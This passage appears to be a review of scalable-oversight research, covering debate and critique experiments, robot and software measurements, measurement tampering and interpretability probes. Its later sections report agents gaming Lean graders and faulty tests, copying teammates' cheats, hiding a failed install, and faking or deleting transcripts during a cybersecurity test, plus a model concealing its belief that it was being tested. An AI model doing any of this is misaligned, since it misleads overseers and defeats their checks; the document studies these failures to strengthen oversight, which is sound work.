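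The penalty for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the default. With $U(a)$ for the action's value to the agent, $q_i$ for the score from overseer $i$ and $a_0$ for the default, the system chooses the action with the highest

$$U(a) - \lambda \sum_i |q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)|.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how cautious the system is. With invented values for the migration, it works like this:

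| Action | Value to the agent | Penalty | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.3 | Score at λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the manager | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | **0** |
| Migrate a copy and keep the old database | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | **0.45** | −0.15 |
| Migrate and delete the old database | 1.0 | 2.0 | **1.0** | 0.4 | −2.0 |

The system deletes the old database at λ = 0, keeps it at 0.3, and asks the manager at 1.5. An overseer's uncertainty can be one of the scores, but overseers don't have to report it. The penalty counts differences in either direction, so it also applies to an action that the overseers like much more than the default.

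The system adjusts its caution according to the harm it observes. The manager sets a target rate of harmful actions, $\alpha$. After each action, the system adds $\eta(\ell - \alpha)$ to $\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\ell$ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.3, a harmful action raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions cancel out one harmful one, so $\lambda$ stays level when one action in 20 does harm.

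Overman and Bayati prove that the average rate of harm can't stay above the target in the long run, even if the situations the agent faces are chosen to defeat the system. With the values in the table and $\lambda$ starting at 0, the average rate is guaranteed to be at most 10% after 100 actions and 5.5% after 1,000. But in their test on software tasks with an agent that sometimes planted vulnerabilities, a 5% target cut the share of tasks solved from 29.0% to 14.3%.

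The guarantee requires a harmless default and a way to observe the harm from each action, although the observations can have some delay or random error. If nobody notices the consent problem, the system records the action as harmless and becomes less cautious. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a long-run average is also the wrong kind of protection against a rare disaster. For example, few companies would accept losing their customer database in one out of 20 migrations.

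### Does the person get any new observations?

An assistant can help the manager reason about the existing evidence, or it can add new evidence. Suppose the migration has another problem. For four minutes during the switch, the old database kept accepting orders while its logging was off, and the agent then erased the database. Nobody knows whether any orders were lost. The comparison in this table comes from analyzing how the methods work, not from an experiment.

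| Method | A log line the manager overlooked | A fact that a new test could reveal | The four unrecorded minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | Critic can point to it | Only if the critic can run tests | Can't recover them |
| Recursive reward modeling | Assistants can point to it | Only if an assistant can run tests | Can't recover them |
| Amplification | Found if someone asks the right subquestion | Only if a subquestion leads to a test | Can't recover them |
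| Debate | Challenger can point to it | Only if a debater can run tests | Can't recover them |
| Process-based training | Manager may see the setting before approving it | Manager can ask for a test first | Manager might refuse to turn off logging |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Model may learn to notice it | No new test | Can't recover them |
| Calibrated conservatism | Overseers may react to it | Needs such tests to measure harm | Might keep the old database |

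Most of the methods help with reasoning and provide new observations only when someone gives the AI tools. Step-by-step approval and calibrated conservatism have an advantage here because they operate before the agent acts, when people can still keep a record or make a backup.

The theory of debate assumes that the necessary observations are available. In the 2026 work on how much a judge must read, the judge can look up the original input as well as the debaters' statements. The 2023 protocol lets the judge consult outside sources such as sensor readings, but someone must already have taken those readings. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin is never revealed. They also require that debaters be unable to fake what they reveal, so a log the agent could have edited is poor evidence in a debate about the agent.

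According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), most findings on debate come from experiments in which the debaters can see reference material that the judge can't. A debater who quotes that material gives the judge a new observation. If the judge then does better, the quotation may have helped more than the argument, and debate wouldn't necessarily help a judge who had the same log as the debaters.

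If two runs leave identical records, debaters can't help a judge tell them apart, however well they argue. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. A debater could help most with the four missing minutes by showing that the evidence isn't enough to determine what happened. The manager would then know to look for a record that the agent never controlled, such as the payment company's list of charges.

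## Does AI assistance work when the judges are human and the agent is stronger?

These methods are hard to test because people who can't tell whether a piece of work is right also can't tell whether an AI helper led them to the right verdict. Sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, gets around this by using tasks that experts can judge and other people can't. Non-experts work with an AI model with more knowledge than they have and try to match the experts' answers, which are used only for scoring.

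Bowman and colleagues ran an early test in 2022. Participants chatted with an unreliable language model while answering exam questions from many academic subjects and questions about long stories. On both sets of questions, people using the model did better than people alone or the model alone.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews work in which critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. For code, OpenAI's critic outperformed individual people, but *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) notes that people working with the critic did no better than the critic alone.

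Debate had a mixed record. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about long stories. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had people debate in front of judges who could not read the story. The judges were right 84% of the time, versus 74% with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% without help to 88%, and the accuracy of weaker models acting as judges from 48% to 76%. But the debaters could quote a story that the judges couldn't see, and Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read it too.

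### Did the people already know the answers?

People with a model's help can outscore it without being able to evaluate any of its output. Suppose someone knows the answers to a fifth of a set of two-option questions and guesses the rest, and so scores 60%. A model scores 75%. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model's answers to the others, they score 80%, assuming the model is equally accurate on both groups of questions. This advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person knows.

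*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of this strategy in the 2022 data. On the exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. The difference was larger in a repeat of the experiment, at 3.6 against 5.8. Longer questioning therefore wasn't associated with better judgment, although hard questions could have caused both the long conversations and the errors. The story questions showed no such pattern, so the strategy probably explains only part of the original success.

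The researchers then ran two experiments on law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), subjects that few participants would know. In one experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions before and after chatting with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The model answered three of the four correctly, and participants knew that it was usually right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying its answers.

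Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong. Across both groups, people gave the right answer 72 times when the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these cases, they caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the chat. Catching contradictions would not work against a model that told a consistent false story.

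In the other experiment, 106 freelancers each read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. Those with suggestions scored 73%, and those without scored 74%. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

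After researching a question, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports existing beliefs. That is reasonable, but a question that misleads a model may also mislead someone who searches the web without seeing the model's answer. Ten people who worked without any AI scored 73% on average, and two of them beat all 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers.

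### Debate with human judges since 2025

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were skeptical. The judges questioned either two AI debaters or one AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the adviser, and had reference documents to cite.

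*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with 507 people and a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. Each person judged one claim about a little-known development in science or technology, and about half of them started with a false belief about the general topic. The debaters had no hidden documents.

| Who judged, and with what help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
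|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: individuals, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues: individuals, one adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues: individuals, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues: individuals, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues: group votes weighted by confidence, debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In the COVID-19 study, debate helped mainstream and skeptical judges about equally. In the 2026 study, the evidence that accuracy improved is stronger than the evidence that final accuracy beat guessing. Final accuracy was 57.6% (53 of 92 people), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 67%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing. Discussing the debate with each other did not make people more accurate. Their confidence did help predict which judgments were correct. Judgments they rated at least 85 out of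 100 for confidence were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments were rated that high.

An adviser who is wrong half the time is also a weak baseline for debate. Rahman and colleagues' breakdown implies that judges were right about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when the adviser was wrong. If judges had responded the same way to a better adviser, one who was right just over 70% of the time would have brought them to 70% accuracy, the same as with debate.

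Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing debate with a model that argues for whichever answer it believes. They knew of no published test with human judges in which an oversight method beat a leading model used this way. Carro and colleagues did not make this comparison either. The weak adviser is still a useful baseline for a different danger, that of people relying on an AI that may be arguing for something false, and debate did protect people from that.

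### Showing evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied fact-checking a chatbot's sentences, a task AI already does better than most people. Their AI rater searched the web and judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters.

The researchers had the AI rater judge each sentence up to 50 times and used the share of its judgments that agreed as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where this share was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3%. Using people's judgments for these sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall, better than either alone. The researchers picked the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, so it might work less well on new ones.

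They then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% where the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters where it was wrong. Showing only search results and quotations from websites worked better, raising accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right without lowering it where the AI was wrong. A two-sided debate neither helped nor misled people, perhaps because it contained twice as much text as any other form of help and many raters ignored it.

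The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy with the quotations. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, unaided raters had improved so much that the quotations no longer helped. Showing raters the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate.

This division of labor limits oversight because no person would check the sentences where the AI is confident. The published percentages imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on those sentences. Even perfect human judgment on the other 280 sentences would bring the system's accuracy to only about 93.5%.

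### When a weaker model stands in for the person

Experiments with model judges are cheaper and can be much larger, but their results don't reliably match those with people. Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to several models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Gemma-3-4B's, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance. Many of these models could already answer the questions correctly, so their accuracy had little room to rise.

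Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, with the weaker model judging the stronger one's answer. The judge could see the whole problem, so a critic could not help by quoting text hidden from the judge. In three pairs, adding a critic raised the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 percentage points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

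Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the pairs that didn't benefit, the judge tended to summarize the critic's objection without testing it. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit of debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* instead proposes helping weak judges by having the AIs cooperate to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that the judge can check.

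These experiments used debate to judge finished answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a model on mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its real accuracy fell during training. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers.

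The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this but keeps the critic from explaining a complicated flaw. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training will usually teach models to exploit the judge unless developers add restrictions like this.

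### How success changes with the capability gap

Engels estimates how much harder oversight becomes as the stronger system pulls ahead. Models play games in which a guard tries to catch or stop an opponent. Each model receives one Elo rating as a guard and another as an opponent, on the scale used in chess. If the ratings are $E_G$ for the guard and $E_H$ for the opponent, the guard's chance of winning is

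$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings give 50%. A guard 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

A separate rating, taken from Chatbot Arena, measures a model's general ability. Engels proposes that skill at a game rises in a straight line with general ability, except that very weak models can't play at all and very strong ones have nothing left to gain. The slope of the line can differ between guards and opponents, so a 400-point gap in general ability may be a much smaller or larger gap in a particular game.

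| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find and vote out a secret enemy | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behavior in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

These estimates allow for oversight in several steps, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed, so three steps that each have an 80% chance of success have only a 51% chance overall. Debate looks much safer than the other games, but a judge would win half the time by guessing.

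The percentages are better for comparing games than for predicting real failures. All the players were models from 2025 or earlier, instructed to deceive, and in Wargames another model decided whether the AI had escaped. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and the working ones were no better hidden. The study had no human guards, so it doesn't show how much stronger than a human overseer an agent could be before oversight fails.

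### Is checking easier than doing?

Leike and colleagues assumed in 2018 that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. Recchia and colleagues cite evidence from 2025 that this assumption can fail. Models often couldn't show what was wrong with a subtly faulty program, even when they could solve the same problem correctly. In Recchia and colleagues' own research experiment, people who checked GPT-4's answer did about as well as the ten people who had to find the answer themselves.

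However, a question with two options is a poor test of the assumption because checking whether A is right is the same task as choosing between A and B, an exception Leike and colleagues had noted. Elasky and colleagues' logic puzzles are a better test because each answer is a whole grid. One judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles, but a critic improved its score for judging a stronger model's answers by 14 percentage points.

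A judge can sometimes evaluate work it couldn't do, but it may need a critic that is better at checking than the judge is. How much better the critic was at checking answers than at producing them didn't predict which pairs of models would benefit.

### Is good judgment impossible or only expensive?

Amodei and colleagues treated oversight mainly as a problem of cost, while Bowman and colleagues worried more about work that people might not be able to judge at all. The experiments support each view in different cases.

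Recchia and colleagues paid freelancers at least $17.50 per question, or about $89,000 for some 5,100 judgments. The freelancers' judgments were no more accurate than GPT-4's answers, which they could have copied in seconds. A later group could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer and scored about the same. More time and money did not improve most of these participants' judgments.

Jain and colleagues had more success with a majority vote among human raters, which raised human accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. They also used AI to judge the easier sentences, which left people only 15% of all the sentences to judge. But voting can't correct a mistake that most raters make.

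In both experiments, experts or more careful raters had already supplied the correct answers, so an organization could have paid them to judge the work instead of relying on AI assistance. When no expert can judge the work, researchers have no correct answers for scoring an experiment. Sandwiching can therefore show that a method helps people reach the level of today's experts, but expecting the method to work beyond that level is extrapolation.

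### Is it circular to rely on AI helpers?

If people need an AI's help to judge another AI, they may face the same problem with the helper. Jain and colleagues warn that a future AI rater might scheme and sabotage its ratings, so people shouldn't trust it fully. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* adds that a person who always defers to a persuasive assistant may contribute nothing. Irving and colleagues rely on competition between debaters to avoid this, but Engels points out that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

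The fact-checking study is the best evidence that a helper doesn't have to be trustworthy to be useful. On the difficult sentences, the AI was less accurate than the people it was helping, yet its quotations improved their judgment. Software had confirmed that each quotation appeared on the website, and people could decide for themselves what it showed. When people also saw the AI's conclusions, they tended to adopt its mistakes.

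Competition between AIs helps less if the judge can't or won't check what they say. The judges that only summarized the critic's objections gained nothing, and the mathematics critic could win by writing long critiques of correct solutions. The circularity is therefore a real problem when people accept a helper's verdict, but they can partly escape it when the helper points them to something they can check.

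### How far do the results transfer to agents?

The experiments mostly used questions with known answers and evidence that fitted into a short text. The debaters in the 2026 human study each wrote three turns of at most 100 words. By contrast, the agent run that Pilditch and colleagues describe produced almost 13 million tokens. An AI assistant that quoted a few hundred words of it could mislead people even if every quotation were accurate.

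The material also stayed the same while participants judged it, so they could reread a claim or run another search. An agent, however, may overwrite a file or change a live database, and then nobody can look up the earlier state. Overseers also have to decide when to look, while each participant was given a specific claim to judge.

Another important difference is that nobody trained the debaters or advisers in the 2025 and 2026 human studies to win over their judges. Kenton and colleagues did train against their judge, and the critic found a weakness they had to correct. Human judges have different weaknesses, and a model trained on their verdicts for long enough might find those too.

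A closer test would give people the records of long agent runs, some with planted silent defects, and have either an AI critic or a pair of AI debaters help them. It should include a comparison group that accepts the agent's report, because assistance that does no better than this group adds nothing. It should also report results separately for the runs where the agent is wrong, because if the agent succeeds in 95% of its runs, people who approve everything will score 95% without catching any failures.

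## When must measurements supplement human judgment, and can they be trusted?

If a robot hand knocks against a glass and the force spikes for 5 milliseconds, a video at 30 frames per second may miss the spike, because its frames are 33.3 milliseconds apart. If each exposure is very short, the chance that a frame falls within the spike is 5/33.3, or 15%. With an exposure of 10 milliseconds, the chance that a frame overlaps part of the spike rises to 45%. But even a frame from the right moment may show only a hand touching a glass, because force is invisible.

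A force sensor that takes a reading every 5 milliseconds would always catch the spike. Contact force is an instrumented metric, a quantity that a sensor, simulator, log or test records. These metrics can give an overseer information that watching can't, but someone has to choose the right ones, and they are useful only if the agent can't fake them.

### What robot measurements add

Wang, Ung and colleagues (2025), in *RoboEval*, a benchmark revised in 2026, compared six robot policies on eight two-handed tasks in simulation. Besides success, they recorded 13 other measures, including these:

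- **Jerk** is how abruptly the robot's acceleration changes.
- **Collisions** are contacts between two parts of the robot, or between the robot and its surroundings.
- **Slips** are occasions when an object in the robot's grip unintentionally loses contact with the gripper.

A computer can estimate jerk from four positions in a row, $x_1$ to $x_4$, with a time $\Delta t$ between them:

$$\text{jerk} = \frac{(x_4 - x_1) - 3(x_3 - x_2)}{(\Delta t)^3}.$$

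A hand that moves 1 centimeter in each tenth of a second has a jerk of zero. If it moves 2 centimeters in the last tenth instead, the formula gives 10 m/s³. The benchmark averages the size of the jerk over the whole run.

On each task, Wang and colleagues checked whether the policy with the highest success rate was also the best on each of the other 13 measures. It was best in only 34 of the 104 comparisons. A policy picked at random would be best in about 17, so success is associated with good execution, but only loosely. Several of the measures also overlap (the two measures of jerk, for example, nearly always rise and fall together), so the 104 comparisons provide less evidence than 104 independent ones would.

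The robot policies ACT and π0.5 packed a box with similar success but moved very differently. ACT is a small policy trained separately for each task, and π0.5 is a larger general-purpose model.

| Packing a box | Success | Average jerk of the hands | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 54% | 27.6 m/s³ | 4.6 m |
| ACT | 48% | 6.8 m/s³ | 1.7 m |
| People operating the robot by remote control | Successful runs only | 28.2 m/s³ | 1.3 m |

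The gap in success could easily be due to chance, while the gaps in jerk and path length are too large for that. But jerk needs interpretation. In the last row, people had about the same jerk as π0.5 but were faster and more reliable than either policy. Wang and colleagues attribute people's jerk to the small corrections they make when operating a robot remotely, and say that the policies' smoothness doesn't reflect better control.

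Jerk is also harder to measure on a real robot than in a simulator, which gives every position exactly. At 100 readings a second, an error of a tenth of a millimeter in one position would appear as a jerk of 100 m/s³ or more. Engineers can smooth the readings to remove such errors, but smoothing may also remove a real jolt.

In *Tabero*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how hard a simulated gripper squeezed objects. They defined average grip force as the mean force while the gripper was touching something, and peak grip force as the mean of the highest 5% of readings in a run. They gave robots the same tasks with words such as "firmly" or "gently" in the instruction.

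| Policy | Instruction | Success | Average grip force | Peak grip force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a sense of touch | Firmly | 87% | 31.3 N | 61.3 N |
| With a sense of touch | Gently | 79% | 8.5 N | 19.9 N |
| Without touch | Firmly | 86% | 35.8 N | 65.7 N |
| Without touch | Gently | 87% | 34.6 N | 65.0 N |

The policy without touch sensing barely responded to the word "gently", yet it succeeded more often than the policy that did respond. An overseer who compared only success rates would choose the wrong policy for handling eggs.

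Even these metrics could miss the spike on the glass. Tabero records force 20 times a second, so if each reading captures a single instant, a 5-millisecond spike would fall between readings 90% of the time. The peak metric would also dilute a spike that was recorded, because it averages the top 5% of readings. In a 10-second run, that is the highest 10 of 200 readings. If nine of them are 20 newtons and one is 100, the reported peak is 28.

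### Do automatic labels agree with people?

*SAFESTAGE* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) used a simulator to check whether robots completed tasks safely. In one task, a robot must move a coffee can onto a plate, but a bottle is resting on the can. If the robot simply grabs the can, the bottle falls, but the can still reaches the plate and the run counts as a success. Four policies completed about 34% of their runs with ordinary instructions, and 71% of those successes broke a safety requirement. Every task was built to include an unsafe shortcut, so the share of unsafe successes would probably be lower in everyday work.

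The safety labels came from software that could read each object's position, speed and contacts. To check the labels, Luo and colleagues had people watch 240 videos and judge whether each run met its safety requirement, without seeing the labels. The published percentages imply that their judgments matched the labels on 231 videos. In seven of the other nine, the software found a violation and the person didn't.

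Those seven may be false alarms or violations that people missed. Luo and colleagues warn that brief contacts, small breaches of a safe distance and subtle changes in position can be hard to see in a video, so they don't treat the human labels as the truth. The human labelers had an advantage over an ordinary overseer because they knew which safety requirement to check in each video.

The close match is good evidence that the software can replace people in spotting visible violations, which would save a lot of time. It is weaker evidence that the software can detect invisible ones. The software ignores contacts weaker than 0.1 newtons or shorter than several frames, and the simulator updates its physics only every 8.3 milliseconds. Both the software and the viewer would probably miss a 5-millisecond contact.

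### Measurements of software

It is easier to measure what an agent does on a computer, where other programs can record its actions exactly.

| Measurement | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Record of changed files | The agent edited a test or deleted a file that its summary doesn't mention | Whether a change was right, and changes outside the recorded folders |
| Independent tests | The program breaks a requirement | Requirements that nobody wrote a test for |
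| Log of actions | The agent sent data to another server and then deleted its copy | Why the agent did it |

Some errors that people struggle to find are easy to measure. When a Magentic-UI agent reported three items in a shopping cart that held two, a program could have counted the items. Someone has to think of the right test for a silent defect such as the ignored refund, but the test can then run after every change without tiring a reviewer.

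The measurement should come from somewhere other than the agent's report. In the CUDA example, the agent hid a failed installation by discarding the error messages. But when a program finishes, it gives the operating system a number that indicates success or failure. If the system records that number separately, discarding the messages no longer hides the failure. The agent could get around this by running the installer inside another command that always reports success. A short calculation on the graphics chip would be harder to fake, because it works only if CUDA does.

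### When judgment alone is not enough

People need measurements if any of these conditions holds:

- **The event is too brief to see.** The 5-millisecond spike is an example.
- **The quantity is invisible.** Examples are the torque in a robot's joints and the data that a downloading tool secretly sends elsewhere.
- **There is more to check than anyone can read.** A random sample will probably miss a disaster that happens once.
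- **Success and failure look the same.** An example is a fake grasp that looks identical to a real one on video.

The last condition is the easiest to overlook, because nothing in the trace gives the overseer a reason to look further. One way to find such cases is to ask, before the agent starts, how the trace would differ if the agent failed each requirement. If nobody can name a difference, the overseer needs another measurement. It has to be in place before the run, because nobody can measure a force afterward if no sensor recorded it.

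### What still needs a person

Measurements cover only goals that someone has turned into a number. In the robot preference studies, people noticed clumsiness and lucky successes that the progress score left out. Nobody has a formula for whether an apology to a customer sounds sincere or whether a new feature is worth having. People can score such things, but those scores are human judgments and have the same weaknesses.

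Someone also has to decide how much of a measured quantity is acceptable. He, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care*, tested a simulated robot that helps bathe a person. It completed 72.9% of its runs, but only 56.4% once the researchers also required it to touch the right part of the body with a safe amount of force. They set the force limit at 35% of the level at which people start to feel pain. With the same sensor readings, the success rate would have been 35.0% at a limit of 20% and 72.1% at a limit of 100%. The right limit depends on who is being bathed and what they would accept.

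A single measurement can also reward an agent for doing very little. The safest bathing robot in the same study pressed very lightly and completed only 27.9% of its runs, often failing because it was too gentle to scrub or push. In *RoboEval*, one policy had no slips on a task that required handing a cube from one hand to the other, but it also made almost no progress, and a robot can't drop a cube it hasn't grasped. People have to weigh such measurements against each other, and the right balance depends on whether the robot is handling something fragile, like eggs, or sturdy, like bricks.

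### The diamond in the vault

The robots in these benchmarks had no access to the software that measured them. Agents that work on computers often do, and they may find it easier to change the measurement than to do the work. Measurement tampering means making a measurement look good without achieving the outcome it is supposed to indicate.

In 2021, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, illustrated the problem with the example of an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. The AI controls the vault's equipment, and its owners check on the diamond through a camera. They could train the AI to choose plans that leave a diamond visible on the screen. But letting a thief take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera would look the same on screen as keeping the diamond safe.

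An AI that can predict the consequences of its plans may well represent internally that the diamond is gone. Getting the AI to report this is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The obvious approach is to train it to answer questions such as "is the diamond in the vault?", using examples where the owners know the answer.

Two strategies earn full marks on those examples. The AI can report what it knows, or it can report what it predicts a person looking at the camera image would believe. The answers differ only when the image fools people, and in those cases the owners can't supply the correct answer for training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* formalizes this worry in a proof.

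More sensors would make the theft harder to hide. For example, if the owners put a scale under the diamond, the thief would need to leave a stone of the same weight. But the AI could still learn to predict what people would conclude from the camera and the scale together, so the training problem remains.

### Detecting a tampered measurement

In 2023, Redwood Research, another nonprofit, built four sets of text examples to study the narrower problem of detecting tampered measurements. Each example comes with several measurements of whether something happened. When all of them are positive, a detector has to decide whether the thing really happened or something tampered with the measurements. The detector can learn from a model that predicts the measurements accurately, on the theory that such a model must represent the difference between a real success and a fake one. The best methods beat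 simple alternatives on most of the sets but were far from solving the problem. The models are now old, but the setup still usefully describes what a detector has to do.

The pattern of readings can sometimes reveal tampering. Suppose three sensors each fail to detect a diamond that is present 5% of the time, independently of each other. Without tampering, all three should detect it in about 86% of checks. They would all detect it in thirty checks in a row only about 1% of the time, so such a streak suggests that something is producing the readings artificially. This test works against crude tampering, but an agent that knew the usual error rate could add some fake errors.

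### Agents that game tests

A program that checks mathematical proofs is one of the most reliable measuring instruments, but agents can exploit the way people set it up. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on unsolved problems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The grading program blocked a few commands that allowed cheating, but not the one that defines notation. An agent found that it could use that command to change what the symbols in a conjecture meant, so that the same text stated something trivially true. It saved the trick as a breakthrough for later runs. The platform also added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The group soon had accepted "solutions" to all 34 remaining problems.

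*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this kind of spread, with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The only way to pass was to write code specially for that test, which the instructions forbade. Agents could instead submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. Agents on a team could read a record of their teammates' code, labeled as accepted or not.

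| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agents' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after review by an AI that rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

These figures come from different experiments, so small differences mean little, but an accepted cheat clearly had a very large effect. This seems to be partly because agents took acceptance as permission. Simply telling lone agents that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

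Permission can't be the whole explanation, because many agents also copied cheats that had been rejected. They could learn from the record how to pass a test that honest code couldn't pass. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which would usually count as excellent oversight, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Catching a cheat therefore isn't enough to prevent copying if other agents can still read it.

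Cheating also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on another problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. The gap nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the old agent's notes. This suggests starting a fresh agent can help, though 39% of the new agents still cheated.

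Warnings worked when they came early. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and two cut it to 2. But once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning. Admitting in the record that the test was faulty also reduced copying, from 86% to 44% in one model but only from 95% to 81% in another.

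Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat, and many of the other results come from a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The experiments show that a bad test can cause much more trouble when agents work together than when each works alone. But the percentages don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where honest code can usually pass, because every problem contained a test that honest work failed and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

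### Agents that edit the record

A log is also less useful if the agent can write to it. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) summarizes an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, and they researched how to fake, edit or delete them. METR found successful but small-scale faking in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out that it had missed more skillful edits.

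The transcripts were still useful, since investigators relied on them to reconstruct the incident. OpenAI also believes its monitor for written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the monitor wasn't running.

### Reading a model's internals

An overseer can also try to measure what happens inside the model. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that learns to recognize a particular pattern in them. Vaid trained one on a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to detect permission to cheat. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (having explicit permission), agents scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without a label. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this only weakly supports the idea that acceptance registers as permission.

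In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an LLM's activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the descriptions alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Someone who read only what the model wrote would have counted those runs as evidence of how it behaves unwatched.

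Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so a description could contain enough information to rebuild the activation and still mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt to see whether the model's behavior changed as expected.

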